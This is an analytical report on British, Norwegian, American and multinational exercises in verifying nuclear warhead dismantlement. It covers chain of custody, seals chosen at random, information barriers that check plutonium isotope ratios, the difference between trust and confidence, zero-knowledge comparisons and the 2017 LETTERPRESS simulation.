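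The day also exposed a misunderstanding about the building. The hosts explained that it was only a place to receive a bomb for inspection, not a long-term store. They would not tell the inspectors where the long-term store was or how it was designed, so the inspectors could not see where a bomb had been before it reached them. The inspectors had asked to take radiation measurements as early in the process as possible. They had also asked to see all ten Odins to check the declared number, but on the visit they saw only one container.

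The hosts then limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes, and allowed two visits so that the whole team could see the building. They cited explosives and radiation safety rules, but they also wanted short visits by small groups because these are easier to control. In Norway both teams had noticed that a cynical host could use safety rules in this way, and here the hosts partly did so. The inspectors would have found it hard to object, since the rules were plausible and the inspectors could not check whether 75 minutes was really the limit.

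### A room or a building

On the second day the inspectors passed through several layers of security. The first checkpoint worked much as it had in Norway. Escorts then led them past shrouded parts of the site to a second checkpoint, with more identity checks and detection equipment. At the storage and receipt facility they changed into protective clothing at a "change barrier", which was there for safety but also made it harder to carry anything in or out.

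Inside, the inspectors had to stay on marked walkways, away from the walls and the container. The hosts again checked all notes and gave the inspectors photocopies of the cleared pages.

All this surprised the inspectors, because the hosts had mentioned their precautions only briefly the day before. It also used up much of their time. The inspectors had expected 75 minutes in the room with the container, because they took "the facility" to mean that room. The hosts meant the whole building, including the change barrier, so the 75 minutes started while the inspectors were still changing their clothes.

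This could have happened without bad faith on either side, because they had agreed on a number without agreeing on what it measured. VERTIC had warned of this after the 2008 exercise, but the same documents were still in use two years later. A sentence in the agreement saying when the clock would start would have settled the matter.

The limit of four people also split the inspectors between buildings, and they struggled to communicate and coordinate. They found the safety rules more intrusive than they had expected, even though several of them knew inspections well. They thought a real inspection would probably need several familiarisation visits first.

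### Seals chosen at random

The hosts insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment, so that the inspectors could not take secret measurements. This meant that a host could supply seals prepared to open without leaving a trace. The inspectors could examine a seal thoroughly only by taking it apart, which made it unusable.

The two sides settled on random selection. The hosts presented seals of an agreed type that had not yet been in the high-security area, and the inspectors picked two sets. They dismantled and tested one set off the site. The other set went into a clear plastic bag under "dual custody", meaning that the hosts carried the bag and the inspectors kept it in sight.

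As an invented example, suppose the hosts offer 20 seals, and the inspectors randomly choose five to test and five to use. If the hosts have doctored ten, the chance that all five tested seals are sound is less than 2%. If they have doctored only one, it has a one-in-four chance of being tested and an equal chance of being used. Random selection makes widespread tampering very risky but gives much weaker protection against a single bad seal. It also works only if the tests can recognise a doctored seal.

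The method works only if the seals on the container are the ones the inspectors chose. In the exercise, both sides lost sight of the seals at times between choosing them and attaching them to the container. A dishonest host could have swapped the bag at one of those times, and the tests on the first set would then have given no evidence about the seals in use. Even with extra escorts, the hosts found the sealing difficult to manage.

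At the container, the hosts' staff put on the seals and took reference photographs. One inspector then walked up to check that the seals were secure. The participants called this arrangement "awkward". The two sides had also agreed that the seal reader and its data needed similar protection, but they ran out of time to discuss how. Random selection was the most useful new idea of the exercise, but it failed because a plastic bag was not watched properly. A real inspection would need to plan the movements of each piece of equipment as carefully as those of the bomb.

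### Objectives met, with low confidence

The official assessment was that the inspectors completed the objectives of the visit but had low confidence in what they had learned. This is true if the objectives are read generously. The inspectors got into the building, saw the container and tried the seals. They could not identify how someone might divert material, because they had no building plans and could not move around freely. They gained an overview of the building but did not understand how its work fitted into the dismantlement as a whole.

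They also could not judge how well a seal or a radiation detector would work on the container, because they did not know how it was built. They knew so little about the building that they suspected the hosts might be able to fool the detector. The objective was to "consider" a strategy for future monitoring. They did so, but the two governments' 2015 paper acknowledges that the visit produced no suitable strategy.

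The hosts had kept their secrets, and the governments concluded that foreign inspectors should be able to enter a high-security site under strict, well-structured procedures. The exercise gives this some support, because AWE's staff knew from experience how to control visitors. But it took place in a low-security building unrelated to warheads, so the hosts risked little if a precaution failed.

### Does a helpful host raise confidence?

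After comparing the 2010 exercise with the earlier ones, Norway and the United Kingdom believed that a collaborative atmosphere and a proactive host could make inspections easier and increase confidence. Most people would expect this, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the planners changed nearly everything at once.

In June 2009 British inspectors spent several days at Norwegian research institutes, where the hosts had instructions to cooperate and the information barrier gave four green lights. In December 2010 a team from a different country looked at a container and checked its seals in one building on a British weapons site, with at most 75 minutes per group. Any of these differences could have lowered the second team's confidence, even if the hosts' attitude had no effect.

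The 2008 familiarisation visit is a fairer comparison because it had a similar purpose, but the inspectors toured many more buildings then, and security was lighter. The planners also did not measure confidence on a common scale, so nobody can say how much it fell.

A more specific problem with the lesson is that the planners' instructions made the hosts both less helpful in manner and less willing to share information, so the exercise can't show how much each affected the inspectors' confidence. The reasons the inspectors gave for their doubts mostly concern information: they had no plans, no details of the container and unclear descriptions of the building. A brusque host who shared the plans might have left them more confident than a friendly one who withheld them. Planners could test this by running the same visit in the same building with several new teams, changing only the hosts' manner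 for some and only the information shared for others.

The inspectors were also right to report low confidence, because they had seen little. The 2009 inspectors, by contrast, had reported high confidence in the chain of custody although they knew of moments when the hosts could have removed material. A host that planned to cheat would have good reason to be friendly and helpful. Secrecy does not show that a host is cheating, because even a state that means to comply will probably want to reveal as little as possible, as McNeill, Borgo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gameful Simulations for Exploring Nuclear Arms Control Treaty Verification*.

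By 2015 the governments had become more careful. They still saw advantages in a proactive host, but wrote that only agreed and unambiguous procedures can reduce the risk that either side changes its behaviour. They thought ad hoc visits would rarely be worth much, because a cautious host would restrict them heavily. Better procedures have to be in place before the inspectors arrive, and preparing them takes time. A plant may need to rewrite its working rules to admit visitors, and its national regulators may all have to approve the changes.

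### Twelve countries in London

A year after the exercise, from 7 to 9 December 2011, the two governments held a workshop in London. Twelve non-nuclear-weapon states sent officials, including Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, and the United States sent experts. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Report on the UKNI Non Nuclear Weapon States Workshop*, delegates found the fictional scenario realistic but warned that real inspections might be more hostile. They also thought that participants with different cultural backgrounds, personalities or experience might have produced different results. The Norwegians' excellent English had probably helped, and other pairs of countries could not assume they would have the same advantage.

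The delegates discussed a purpose-built dismantlement site, which the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment had recommended the year before, and judged that its cost would very likely be prohibitive. They agreed that inspectors could never be completely certain while a host kept secrets. They asked "how much confidence is enough?" but did not find an answer. According to the report, the field still had to work out how to define and measure confidence, and how much would be enough.

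### Student inspectors

One attempt to measure confidence used students. The University of Oslo and King's College London had run a first student inspection in June 2011 at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, using a simplified version of the Torland scenario. Norway's foreign ministry paid for two more in June 2012, one with King's and one with the University of Hamburg. These were mainly for teaching. According to the University of Oslo's *Capacity building and education in nuclear disarmament*, graduate students in the Oslo seminars negotiated the rules of an inspection and then carried it out in a laboratory.

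From 2013, King's and the British–Norwegian programme designed a new series of exercises that would also serve as research. They had held six by April 2015, with students from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The total had reached eight by November 2016, according to *Disarmament Verification* (Reistad, 2016). The first findings came from six of the exercises, as *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) explains. Neither that paper nor the two governments' 2015 paper gives the number of students who took part.

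The organisers tried to avoid the confusion of 2010 by fixing the treaty's aims, the inspection procedures and the rules of access in advance. They also gave the students lectures on verification, followed by background papers and a briefing on their mission. Clear rules matter for research because when teams lose confidence through misreading a badly written rule, researchers learn more about the rule than about how inspectors judge a host.

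*Seminar on disarmament in Oslo* (Sahling, 2014) describes the version that the Hamburg students played in the summer of 2014. They had to deal with a break in the chain of custody at a site already under inspection, rather than follow a bomb through dismantlement. An emergency had cut off the cameras in a store for nuclear weapon components, and the students had to establish that nothing illegal had happened during the blackout and that every component was still in its place.

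British and Norwegian experts played the site's operators. The students negotiated with them for access, inspected the store and tried to reconstruct events from what the operators told them. A Scotland Yard detective and a former member of the United Nations team that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes helped the students prepare.

The blackout was a good problem for studying trust because inspectors can count components and examine seals afterward, but they cannot recover the missing footage. They have to decide whether to believe the host's explanation of those hours. The same question had come up by accident in 2009, when an unbriefed employee disturbed some seals.

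The King's team looked at two kinds of influence on the students' conclusions: technical information, which they linked to confidence, and human factors, which they linked to trust. They collected data through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation, and also asked students for their views during the exercise. Allen and colleagues call the simulations tightly controlled. The 2015 paper says the team controlled and observed both kinds of factor but does not list which ones they changed from one exercise to the next, or by how much, so it is difficult to tell whether these were experiments in the strict sense or carefully organised case studies.

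### What the King's team found

Bowen, Elbahtimy and colleagues published the full results in a book, *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2018). They argue that complete verification is technically impossible, so inspectors always work with some uncertainty, and their perceptions of the host can affect the outcome. In a review for the academic network H-Net, Steven Brunts (2020) of Air University reports their main finding that trust plays a "subtle but powerful role" in verification and fills the gaps where inspectors can observe nothing. The team thought it could even be dangerous to treat verification as a purely technical process.

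An American–British exercise in 2010 and 2011 also showed that participants' confidence was easily disrupted, according to *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

The finding is believable, but it covers only what inspectors feel and say. Neither Brunts's review nor the 2015 paper reports how often students who trusted their hosts reached the wrong conclusion. The American field test of 1967 scored each judgment against the truth. Scoring the student exercises the same way would show whether trust misleads inspectors or only makes them more comfortable.

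The authors say that their conclusions are not exhaustive, and that the subject needs more study where the two sides are adversaries or one may be deceiving the other. Verification is most needed under those conditions. Brunts guesses that trust would matter far more between adversaries, but the simulations did not test this.

The researchers were also close to the programme they were studying. According to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's profile of *King's College London*, Hassan Elbahtimy, one of the four authors, had observed the 2008 and 2009 exercises while at VERTIC, and King's ran the project with AWE and the Norwegian institute. Experts from AWE and the institute also co-wrote the 2016 paper. The researchers' unusual familiarity with the problem probably improved the scenarios, but no team from outside the programme has repeated the study.

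### Why friendliness is not evidence

The project's most useful product may be its distinction between confidence and trust. The King's team defines confidence as a judgment based on evidence, and trust as a positive expectation about someone else's motives and intentions. People use the two words almost interchangeably in everyday speech, but inspectors who do so can fool themselves.

Norway and the United Kingdom explain that trust and confidence can exist without each other. Allies may trust each other completely but have no way to detect a broken promise, while enemies who expect the worst of each other may still be sure that they would detect a violation. They conclude that a dismantlement inspection has to produce high confidence whatever the level of trust. The book gives reason to doubt that inspectors can fully meet this demanding standard, since some of what they accept will always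 rest on trust.

Evidence should make inspectors more confident that a host is honest only if an honest host is more likely to produce it than a dishonest one. To use invented figures, suppose inspectors start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the host is cheating. If honest and dishonest hosts are equally likely to be friendly, a friendly week should leave that figure at 10%. But if seals would survive intact in 99% of honest cases and only 20% of dishonest ones, finding them intact should reduce the chance of cheating to about 2%.

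Inspectors may still feel surer after a pleasant week. The two governments warn that a team can mistake the trust it has built up for confidence in the process. They add that familiarity is useful, because inspectors who know a site's routine and have had consistent information about it will notice when something departs from the pattern. This confidence comes from knowledge of the site, so its value does not depend on whether the inspectors like the people who run it.

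The governments' own list of what raised confidence in the exercises distinguishes confidence from trust less carefully. It includes an unbroken chain of custody for the bomb and an understanding of how the site works, which both supply evidence. It also includes a host's active efforts to help. By the King's definition, such efforts should raise confidence only when they give the inspectors something to check, such as a building plan or another measurement. Otherwise they raise trust. The official lesson of the 2010 exercise also fails to distinguish the two.

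Much of the evidence about warheads has to come from instruments, so the governments regard genuine instrument data as central to confidence. In every exercise so far, the players had mostly either pretended that their instruments were trustworthy or improvised, as they did with the seals in 2010. The information barrier was the only device that Norway and Britain had tried to design from the start so that both sides could trust its result.

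## The information barrier, from cobalt to plutonium

American laboratories had been building information barriers since the 1990s, but had often put the inspectors' needs second. *Designing minimum functionality AMS hardware* (Karpius and Williams, 1999) reports that most earlier systems treated authentication as an afterthought and ran into serious practical problems as a result.

Britain and Norway began with authentication. In 2009 Reistad and colleagues listed the partners' starting assumptions: neither side would trust a device it had not helped to develop, complex electronics would be hard to authenticate, and even experts who succeeded would struggle to prove it to decision-makers who lacked technical training. The partners therefore wanted the simplest device that could do the job.

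### From a spectrum to a light

The device consists of a germanium detector and an electronic unit. The detector sits near a sealed container and produces an electrical pulse for each gamma ray it absorbs. The size of the pulse depends on the gamma ray's energy. The electronic unit sorts the pulses by energy to build a spectrum, in which each isotope appears as a set of peaks. Software then checks whether the peaks fit the declared material.

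A green light means that they do, and a red light means that the material is absent or there is too little of it. Norway and the United Kingdom say the unit gives no other information and deletes everything it has collected as soon as it has shown the result.

The raw data could reveal the warhead's design, so the American paper *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* puts the detectors and the threshold comparison entirely inside the barrier. The operator can reach only the display, controls and power supply, and anything that crosses the barrier must pass through a filter that lets out only unclassified information.

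The partners chose germanium because it separates gamma rays of nearly equal energy, which makes a correct answer more likely and the device harder to spoof. But it also records a more detailed spectrum, so a leak through the barrier would reveal more of the host's secrets. At first the partners also left the detector out of the project, which kept the work manageable, but a doctored detector could feed false pulses to an electronic unit that nobody had tampered with.

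### Cobalt first, then plutonium

The partners built two prototypes from one design. AWE built one in Britain, and two Norwegian institutes, the Institute for Energy Technology and FFI, built the other. Both were designed to detect cobalt-60, which let the two teams discuss every technical problem openly without referring to weapon material. The partners used the prototypes in the June 2009 exercise after both had passed an agreed series of tests. They completed a second jointly agreed system in 2010.

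Plutonium is harder to recognise than cobalt-60, for which the software only had to find the peaks of one isotope. By 2015 the software also had to compare the amounts of two plutonium isotopes whose gamma rays can have similar energies. Bomb-makers want plutonium-239, while the plutonium in a power reactor's spent fuel has a much higher share of plutonium-240. The exact mixture in a warhead may be secret, so the device tests only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold.

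A ratio has another advantage, which Haugstad (2012), in *Estimering av fissilt materiale i kjernevåpen basert på passive gamma- og nøytronmålinger*, a study for FFI, sets out mathematically. In simplified form, the rate *J* at which a detector records gamma rays of one energy from one isotope is

*J* = *α* × *K* × *M*

Here *M* is the mass of the isotope and *K* is the fraction of its gamma rays that escape from the object. The factor *α* covers things the inspectors can work out, such as how many gamma rays a kilogram of the isotope emits, how far away the detector is and how efficiently it detects them. They cannot work out *K*, because it depends on the shape of the plutonium and on whatever surrounds it.

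Gamma rays of nearly equal energy, however, escape in nearly equal proportions. If the software uses one such gamma ray from each isotope, *K* cancels out:

*M*₂₃₉ / *M*₂₄₀ = (*J*₂₃₉ / *J*₂₄₀) × (*α*₂₄₀ / *α*₂₃₉)

Haugstad suggests pairing the plutonium-239 line at an energy of 652 kiloelectronvolts (keV) with a plutonium-240 line at 642 or 687 keV. The result hardly depends on the object's shape, so the same test should work for many designs.

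The detector still needs enough gamma rays to measure. Haugstad reports that, for a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki, an ideal detector would take around 100,000 hours to register a single gamma ray from plutonium-239's 375 keV line. Newer designs absorb far fewer gamma rays, but absorption varies enormously with materials that the host will not describe. The American scientists on the *Slava* in 1989 saw clear plutonium peaks after 20 minutes, so some assembled warheads can be measured from outside. Tests on bare or canned plutonium can't establish that all of them can.

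The ratio is also the same for ten grams of weapons-grade plutonium as for several kilograms. The British–Norwegian device can therefore support a claim that a container holds plutonium of a certain grade, but not a claim that it holds enough for a bomb.

### Dounreay and the error rates

The first trials on plutonium outside the usual laboratories took place in autumn 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site on the north coast of Scotland. Norway and the United Kingdom report that the samples weighed hundreds of grams each and covered a range of isotopic ratios. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, were present, but the two governments do not report that these inspectors assessed the device.

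The partners then changed the analysis to make it more accurate. In 2014 they tested the new version on internationally recognised standard samples. They used the results to estimate how often the device would wrongly show green or red in a laboratory, but their 2015 paper does not report either rate.

To see why those figures matter, suppose the threshold is 10, the inverse of the Trilateral Initiative's limit, and the device's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5. An honest host presents an item with a true ratio of 11. This is two standard deviations above the threshold, so if the errors are normally distributed, the device shows red 2.3% of the time.

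If the inspectors take four readings, as they did in Norway, the chance of at least one false red rises to 1 − 0.977⁴, or about 9%. Roughly one inspection in eleven would then produce an apparent violation even if the host were honest.

The two sides could agree to repeat any red reading once and accept the second reading if it is green. This would cut false reds at each stage to about 0.05%, but it would also help a cheat, because an item with a true ratio of 9 would pass 4.5% of the time instead of 2.3%. Measuring for longer is a better way to reduce random error, since counting four times as many gamma rays roughly halves it.

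Neither remedy removes a bias. If radiation from something else in the room lowers every reading by 1, the genuine item appears to have a ratio of 10 and fails half the time, however long the measurement lasts. This is hard to diagnose from a single light, which looks the same for a reading of 9.9 as for a reading of 3.

Material with a ratio far above the threshold is less likely to fail by chance. Haugstad uses a published estimate of weapons-grade plutonium with 93.3% plutonium-239 and 6.0% plutonium-240, a ratio of about 15.6. With the invented error of 0.5, such an item would almost never fail by chance. Setting the threshold well below the declared material's ratio therefore protects an honest host and reveals less about the exact composition, but it also lets lower-grade plutonium pass.

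The 2015 paper describes the device as a research tool that can confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. It was still unclear what a green light would mean for an unknown object in a working weapons plant.

### Who had the box last?

Even a device with a tiny error rate is useless if one side has tampered with it. The host has reason to fear that inspectors could modify the device to store or transmit the spectrum, and inspectors have reason to fear that the host could add a hidden switch that turns the light green on command. Testing the device on known sources might not expose the switch, because the device could work correctly until someone triggered it.

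Each side wants to be the last to examine the box, so no order of checks satisfies both. Once the box has measured a warhead, the host may also refuse to let anyone open it, in case it still holds some of the data.

Joint design solves part of the problem. Both sides know what each component is for and what the finished box should contain, so they can recognise something that does not belong. The partners used standard commercial parts and made the unit easy to look inside, and neither had to accept the other's description of a finished product. But agreeing on a design does not prove that a particular box was built to it.

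To check the actual box, the partners divided it into modules that the host could swap. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, then take the original away and examine it thoroughly. After a measurement, the host could still release every module except the one that had processed the data.

That exception is serious because a hidden switch would probably do the most damage in the processing module. The inspectors can examine copies of the module beforehand, but never the one that produced the result. As with the randomly chosen seals of 2010, they could easily miss a single bad part.

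Software raises the same difficulty in a less visible form. The partners wrote two versions of the program to find out which would be easier to authenticate. One was in Ada, a programming language that people can read fairly easily. Another program, called a compiler, has to turn Ada into the binary code that the device runs, so anyone who checks the Ada text must also trust the compiler. The other version was in assembly language, which is harder for a person to follow but much closer to the binary code, so a translation tool has less room to introduce something unwanted.

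The 2015 paper does not say which version won. *Software Development and Authentication for Arms Control Information Barriers* (Evans, 2015) describes a way to use formal methods, mathematical techniques for checking that a program meets its specification. These could reduce the need to trust a human reader's attention, but they would not show that the device was running the checked program or that its chips were sound.

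Comparing the two versions also could not test the physics, because both used the same mathematical analysis and would share any mistake in it.

Later Norwegian work found weaknesses of this kind. In *Investigating the method of UK–Norway initiative Information Barrier*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) tested the partners' published algorithm on plutonium data collected during the device's development. Their preliminary results showed some discrepancies in how the software fitted peaks. They also concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and examined how other radioactive sources might spoil the result.

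Two years later, *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) compared the algorithm with PC-FRAM, an established program for working out isotopic composition, using measurements of spent reactor fuel. This is a demanding test because spent fuel contains so many other radioactive substances. The two programs agreed well, with some discrepancies caused by other radioactive isotopes and by the different parts of the spectrum that the programs used. However, the study tested only the calculation and not the physical device, and a warhead inspector would not be measuring spent fuel.

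These studies are a good argument for publishing the algorithm, because faults in a secret one would have lasted longer. But the studies came from institutions that had taken part in the project, so the method still needed scrutiny from people with no stake in it.

Joint design thus gave the partners an agreed description of an untampered device. It was still much harder to show that a particular device matched that description after both sides had handled it. The UK-Norway Initiative reported that delegates at the 2011 London workshop widely accepted that jointly trusted systems still needed major technological development. By 2015 the two governments had also concluded that authentication cannot be planned for a device in isolation, because the risks depend on who carries it, where it is kept overnight and what happens to it after use.

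### Attributes and templates

The British–Norwegian barrier measures attributes against public thresholds, and it needs no secret information before the inspection starts. Its weakness is that many objects can share an attribute. A can of weapons-grade plutonium has the right isotopic ratio even if the plutonium has never been part of a bomb.

Testing more attributes makes a fake harder to build. *Technical SoW for the AMS with IB* (MacArthur et al., 2001) specifies an American system that tests four: the presence of plutonium, its isotopic ratio, its mass and whether it is metallic. The system combines a gamma detector with a neutron counter.

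Neutrons are useful for estimating mass because nearly all of those from weapons-grade plutonium come from plutonium-240. In Haugstad's figures, a kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium emits about 56,000 neutrons a second, 55,000 of them from plutonium-240. If a neutron count implies 20 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays imply 12 times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, the object should contain about 240 grams of plutonium-239.

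But measuring each new attribute also adds to the sensitive information the barrier must hide. Haugstad calculates that combined gamma and neutron measurements of a bare, spherical core could reveal its radius and thickness as well as its mass.

American and British teams built a neutron barrier of this type for a joint exercise in 2011 and tested it extensively in 2013 and 2014. After an operator gives a start command, the system collects and analyses the data and shows whether the plutonium mass passes a threshold (Kerr, Decman and colleagues, 2017, *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System*). It uses a commercial neutron counter, which makes it cheap and quick to assemble. According to the project's summary of the paper, a version for real inspections would probably need more authentication and more protection against tampering.

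A template, the recorded signature of a reference warhead, can be much more specific than an attribute test. In AWE's earlier tests, templates distinguished two types of pit that might both have passed an attribute test.

To use a template, the two sides must first agree that the reference warhead is genuine. If the host supplies a dummy, every identical dummy will match it. A template therefore moves the initialization problem from each warhead to the reference. This is an improvement if inspectors can choose the reference from a deployed missile, because a host would take a large risk by putting fakes there. Inspectors don't have that assurance if the host brings the reference out of storage.

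The template also has to be stored between inspections. The host will not let the inspectors keep a warhead's signature, and the inspectors will not want the host to keep it alone, because the host could substitute another. The two sides therefore need joint custody of the template, without the inspectors learning what it contains. An attribute device avoids this problem because it can delete everything after each reading.

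The match cannot be perfect either, because random error changes the spectrum slightly from one measurement to the next and warheads of one type may differ in age and manufacture. The comparison therefore has to allow some variation, and the more it allows, the fewer real warheads it rejects and the more fakes it accepts. Setting a threshold involves the same tradeoff, but this one is harder to discuss openly because the normal variation between warheads may be secret.

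*Low-resolution gamma-ray spectrometry for an information barrier* criticises earlier template systems because their development was not fully transparent and they might miss some ways of cheating. It proposes an open design that compares three signatures of an object and uses a low-resolution detector, so that the device collects less secret information. The British–Norwegian design instead used germanium, which gives high resolution. Lower resolution is safer for the host, but it also makes forgery easier because a fake has fewer details to match.

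Attributes therefore suit an agreement to store a certain amount of weapons-grade material. A template is better for an agreement to destroy a particular type of warhead, if the inspectors can obtain a reference they trust. Inspectors used a template system in a 2022 exercise at Jülich, Germany.

### Never recording the secret

An information barrier records a secret and relies on electronics to hide it. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a comparison in which the detectors never hold the secret in readable form. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Researchers have since tried to adapt such proofs to AI training runs.

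The inspectors choose a reference warhead, and a beam of neutrons passes through it to an array of detectors. The detectors' neutron counts would normally form an image of the warhead's interior. Before the measurement, however, the host secretly loads the detectors with counts that form the negative of that image, so the beam brings every detector to the same total.

In an invented example, the agreed total is 5,000 and the reference warhead lets 1,200 neutrons through to one detector. The host preloads that detector with 3,800. An identical warhead adds about 1,200, for a total of about 5,000, with a random variation of about 70. If someone has removed material and 1,500 neutrons get through, the total is about 5,300, which is off by more than four times the usual variation. A genuine warhead of any design would produce the same flat pattern, so the inspectors learn only that the objects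 match.

The host could try to disguise a fake by preloading the detectors to suit it. To prevent this, the host must prepare at least two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference and which on the object under test. A set preloaded to suit the fake will give the wrong pattern if it is used on the reference. With two sets, the host has a 50% chance of escaping detection once and about a 3% chance of doing so five times in a row.

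The detectors need no electronics. They can be made of droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so both sides can count the bubbles without trusting a processor. The 2014 paper tested the scheme in computer simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) then demonstrated it in a laboratory, determining whether two arrangements of metal cubes matched without revealing the arrangements.

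That experiment is strong evidence that the physics works, but it did not involve a warhead, a weapons plant or a host with a reason to cheat. The inspectors still need a genuine reference and must keep the preloaded detectors under joint control. The protection also fails when the objects differ, because the uneven totals then contain information about the design. An honest host could therefore reveal secrets by misaligning a real warhead.

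### A processor from 1975

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype information barrier built around the 6502, a processor introduced in 1975 and used in early home computers such as the Apple II. Its manufacturers are very unlikely to have planted a hidden switch for use in a warhead inspection, because nobody had yet imagined such an inspection.

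The chip's age also makes it easier to examine. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to study under an optical microscope, while many modern processors have billions. Each side could buy old chips on the second-hand market instead of accepting them from the other. The prototype could take low-resolution gamma measurements, so a processor of this kind is powerful enough for a simple barrier.

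The vintage barrier addresses the partners' original worry about complex equipment more practically than running two versions of a program on a modern chip. It makes a hidden switch in the original processor very unlikely, but someone could still put a new chip in an old casing, alter the software or tamper with the detector, so inspectors would have to examine samples and watch the device from then on. Both the vintage barrier and the zero-knowledge comparison have worked only in laboratory demonstrations, and neither has yet been used to convince a government that its rival has given up a warhead.

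## The multinational partnership and its first exercises, 2014–2019

The NPT obliged Britain and Norway to choose their test objects carefully. Britain and the United States, however, could test equipment on real warheads because their 1958 agreement lets them share nuclear secrets. In 2011 they staged a mock dismantlement in a working weapons plant. As more countries joined over the next eight years, the exercises moved to a former bomb store and a civilian research centre.

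### Tachonia inspects Avalonia

Americans had been involved in Britain's early studies since October 2000, although Britain had presented the studies as a national effort. Americans played the foreign inspectors in the May 2002 exercise at Burghfield, the AWE plant that assembles and dismantles British warheads. These details come from the two governments' joint report on their first 15 years of work, published by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for warheads. FIIA suggests that Britain kept quiet about the American role partly because George W. Bush's administration did not much like this kind of verification.

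The British made a return visit in 2006 to Pantex, the American assembly plant in Texas. At Burghfield, briefed staff had answered the visitors' questions in their own words without revealing anything sensitive. At Pantex, the hosts read answers written in advance. The scripts protected secrets but made the hosts somewhat less credible, and at first the visitors wondered whether the people reading them really worked there.

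The Pantex visit also suggested that inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons might get less access, because a British visitor with the right clearance could see things that a Norwegian could not. The organisers concluded that they could not have given the visitors as much access if the whole visit had had to be unclassified.

In 2008 the two countries practised following two types of warhead through Burghfield, one based on uranium and the other on plutonium. They had no working information barrier for the exercise, so a physicist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did its job by hand.

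The largest exercise ran from July 2010 to December 2011. The United States played "Tachonia" and the United Kingdom played "Avalonia", two nuclear-armed states checking each other's compliance with an arms reduction treaty (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). The teams first negotiated which radiation detectors and chain-of-custody equipment the monitors could use, then a protocol with detailed procedures for using them.

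These preparations took 18 months and included a familiarisation visit and joint working groups on seals and measurements. In November 2011 the Tachonian monitors came to Burghfield to follow the dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead. The hosts used a detailed mock-up with real fissile material and simulated explosives. It resembled a real weapon much more closely than the cobalt-filled Odin of 2009.

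The monitors' main safeguard was a "Room-within-a-Room". The teams used cameras, tamper-indicating panels, seals and doorway radiation detectors to put a controlled boundary around the dismantlement work, rather than sealing every gap in a building. After seals peeled off the walls in Norway, VERTIC had recommended research on tamper-indicating enclosures, a similar idea on a smaller scale.

The joint report also sets out what monitors need to measure. In the simplest case, one container with both fissile material and high explosive goes into the room, and two containers come out. The monitors want to confirm that one holds fissile material and no explosive, that the other holds explosive and no fissile material, and that none of the fissile material has gone elsewhere.

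Monitors can fairly easily confirm that something is present, because any signal above an agreed threshold will do. Absence is harder to confirm, because shielding can block the signal. The most difficult task is to show that *all* the fissile material is in the right container. Monitors can look for it everywhere else, but then they have to know every place it could be. They could also compare the material that went in with the material that came out, but the technology for this was not fully developed.

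The two governments said the exercise drew attention to the conflict between the host's certification of equipment and the monitors' authentication of it, showed that countries can work together on sensitive verification problems, and gave them practical experience with the equipment. These results are mostly about how to run such an inspection, and they do not include a verdict from the Tachonian monitors on whether Avalonia had dismantled its warhead.

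FIIA considers the exercise a major influence on later British research. The governments concluded from their whole programme that inspections involving non-nuclear-weapon states would be "exceptionally challenging" but feasible. That expectation is reasonable, but the two governments had not tested it, because they were close allies who could share secrets.

### LETTERPRESS

The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, made up of Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, brought Britain's two partners together. Britain hosted its first meeting in 2015. According to Smartt's *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS*, the four countries wanted a realistic, repeatable exercise in facilities representative of real ones, with objects that would reveal nothing useful to a bomb-maker.

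The partners held the exercise, LETTERPRESS, over two weeks in October 2017 at RAF Honington, an air base in eastern England where Britain used to store nuclear weapons. Much of the old infrastructure was still there. The organisers used casings and containers from the WE177, a British bomb withdrawn in 1998, and handled them as crews would handle real weapons.

According to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), the LETTERPRESS scenario covered the period between a warhead's removal from deployment and its delivery for dismantlement. The exercise did not include dismantlement itself. The inspectors had to maintain the chain of custody while warheads were in storage and in transit. They also compared warheads due for dismantlement with warheads that would stay in service.

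This is a more likely job for inspectors in the near future than watching a state give up its last bombs. FIIA notes that monitoring the withdrawal of warheads could help with the next stage of arms control between states that intend to keep some. The job is also harder in one respect, because the inspectors at Honington had to test whether the site's declaration was complete. They could check a declared warhead by going to see it, but they also had to look for warheads that weren't on the list.

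*Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the multinational inspection body succeeded within the game, and that states with and without nuclear weapons both contributed. A senior Swedish participant told FIIA that they had learned more in those two weeks than in any other two weeks of their life. But by October 2019 the four governments had given only general briefings and had not published a detailed report like those on the UK–Norway exercises, so outsiders could not judge what the success consisted of.

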